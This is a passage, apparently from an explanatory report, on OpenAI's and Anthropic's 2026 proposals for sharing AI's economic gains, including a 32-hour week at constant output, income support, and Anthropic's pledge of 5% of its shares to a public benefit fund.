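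AI companies have adopted parts of the same agenda. In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper, which *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) describes as a call to tax AI's winners. OpenAI's paper also proposes that governments encourage trials of a 32-hour week with no loss in pay. The trials should "hold output and service levels constant" (quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains*). OpenAI thus supports the shorter week only where employees can get the same work done, which would give them more free time without creating jobs for anyone else. Voluntary trials would also burden employers much less than a change in overtime law.

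Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), published in June, includes the ability to detect job losses early among its foundations. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, the framework includes temporary income support and investment accounts for the public but postpones taxes on AI use, so the government would pay for most of it. The Windfall Trust wrote that sharing equity with the public would help show whether Anthropic was serious, and noted that the company had not promised to do so. In October, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*), which is a tenth of what Sanders's levy would take.
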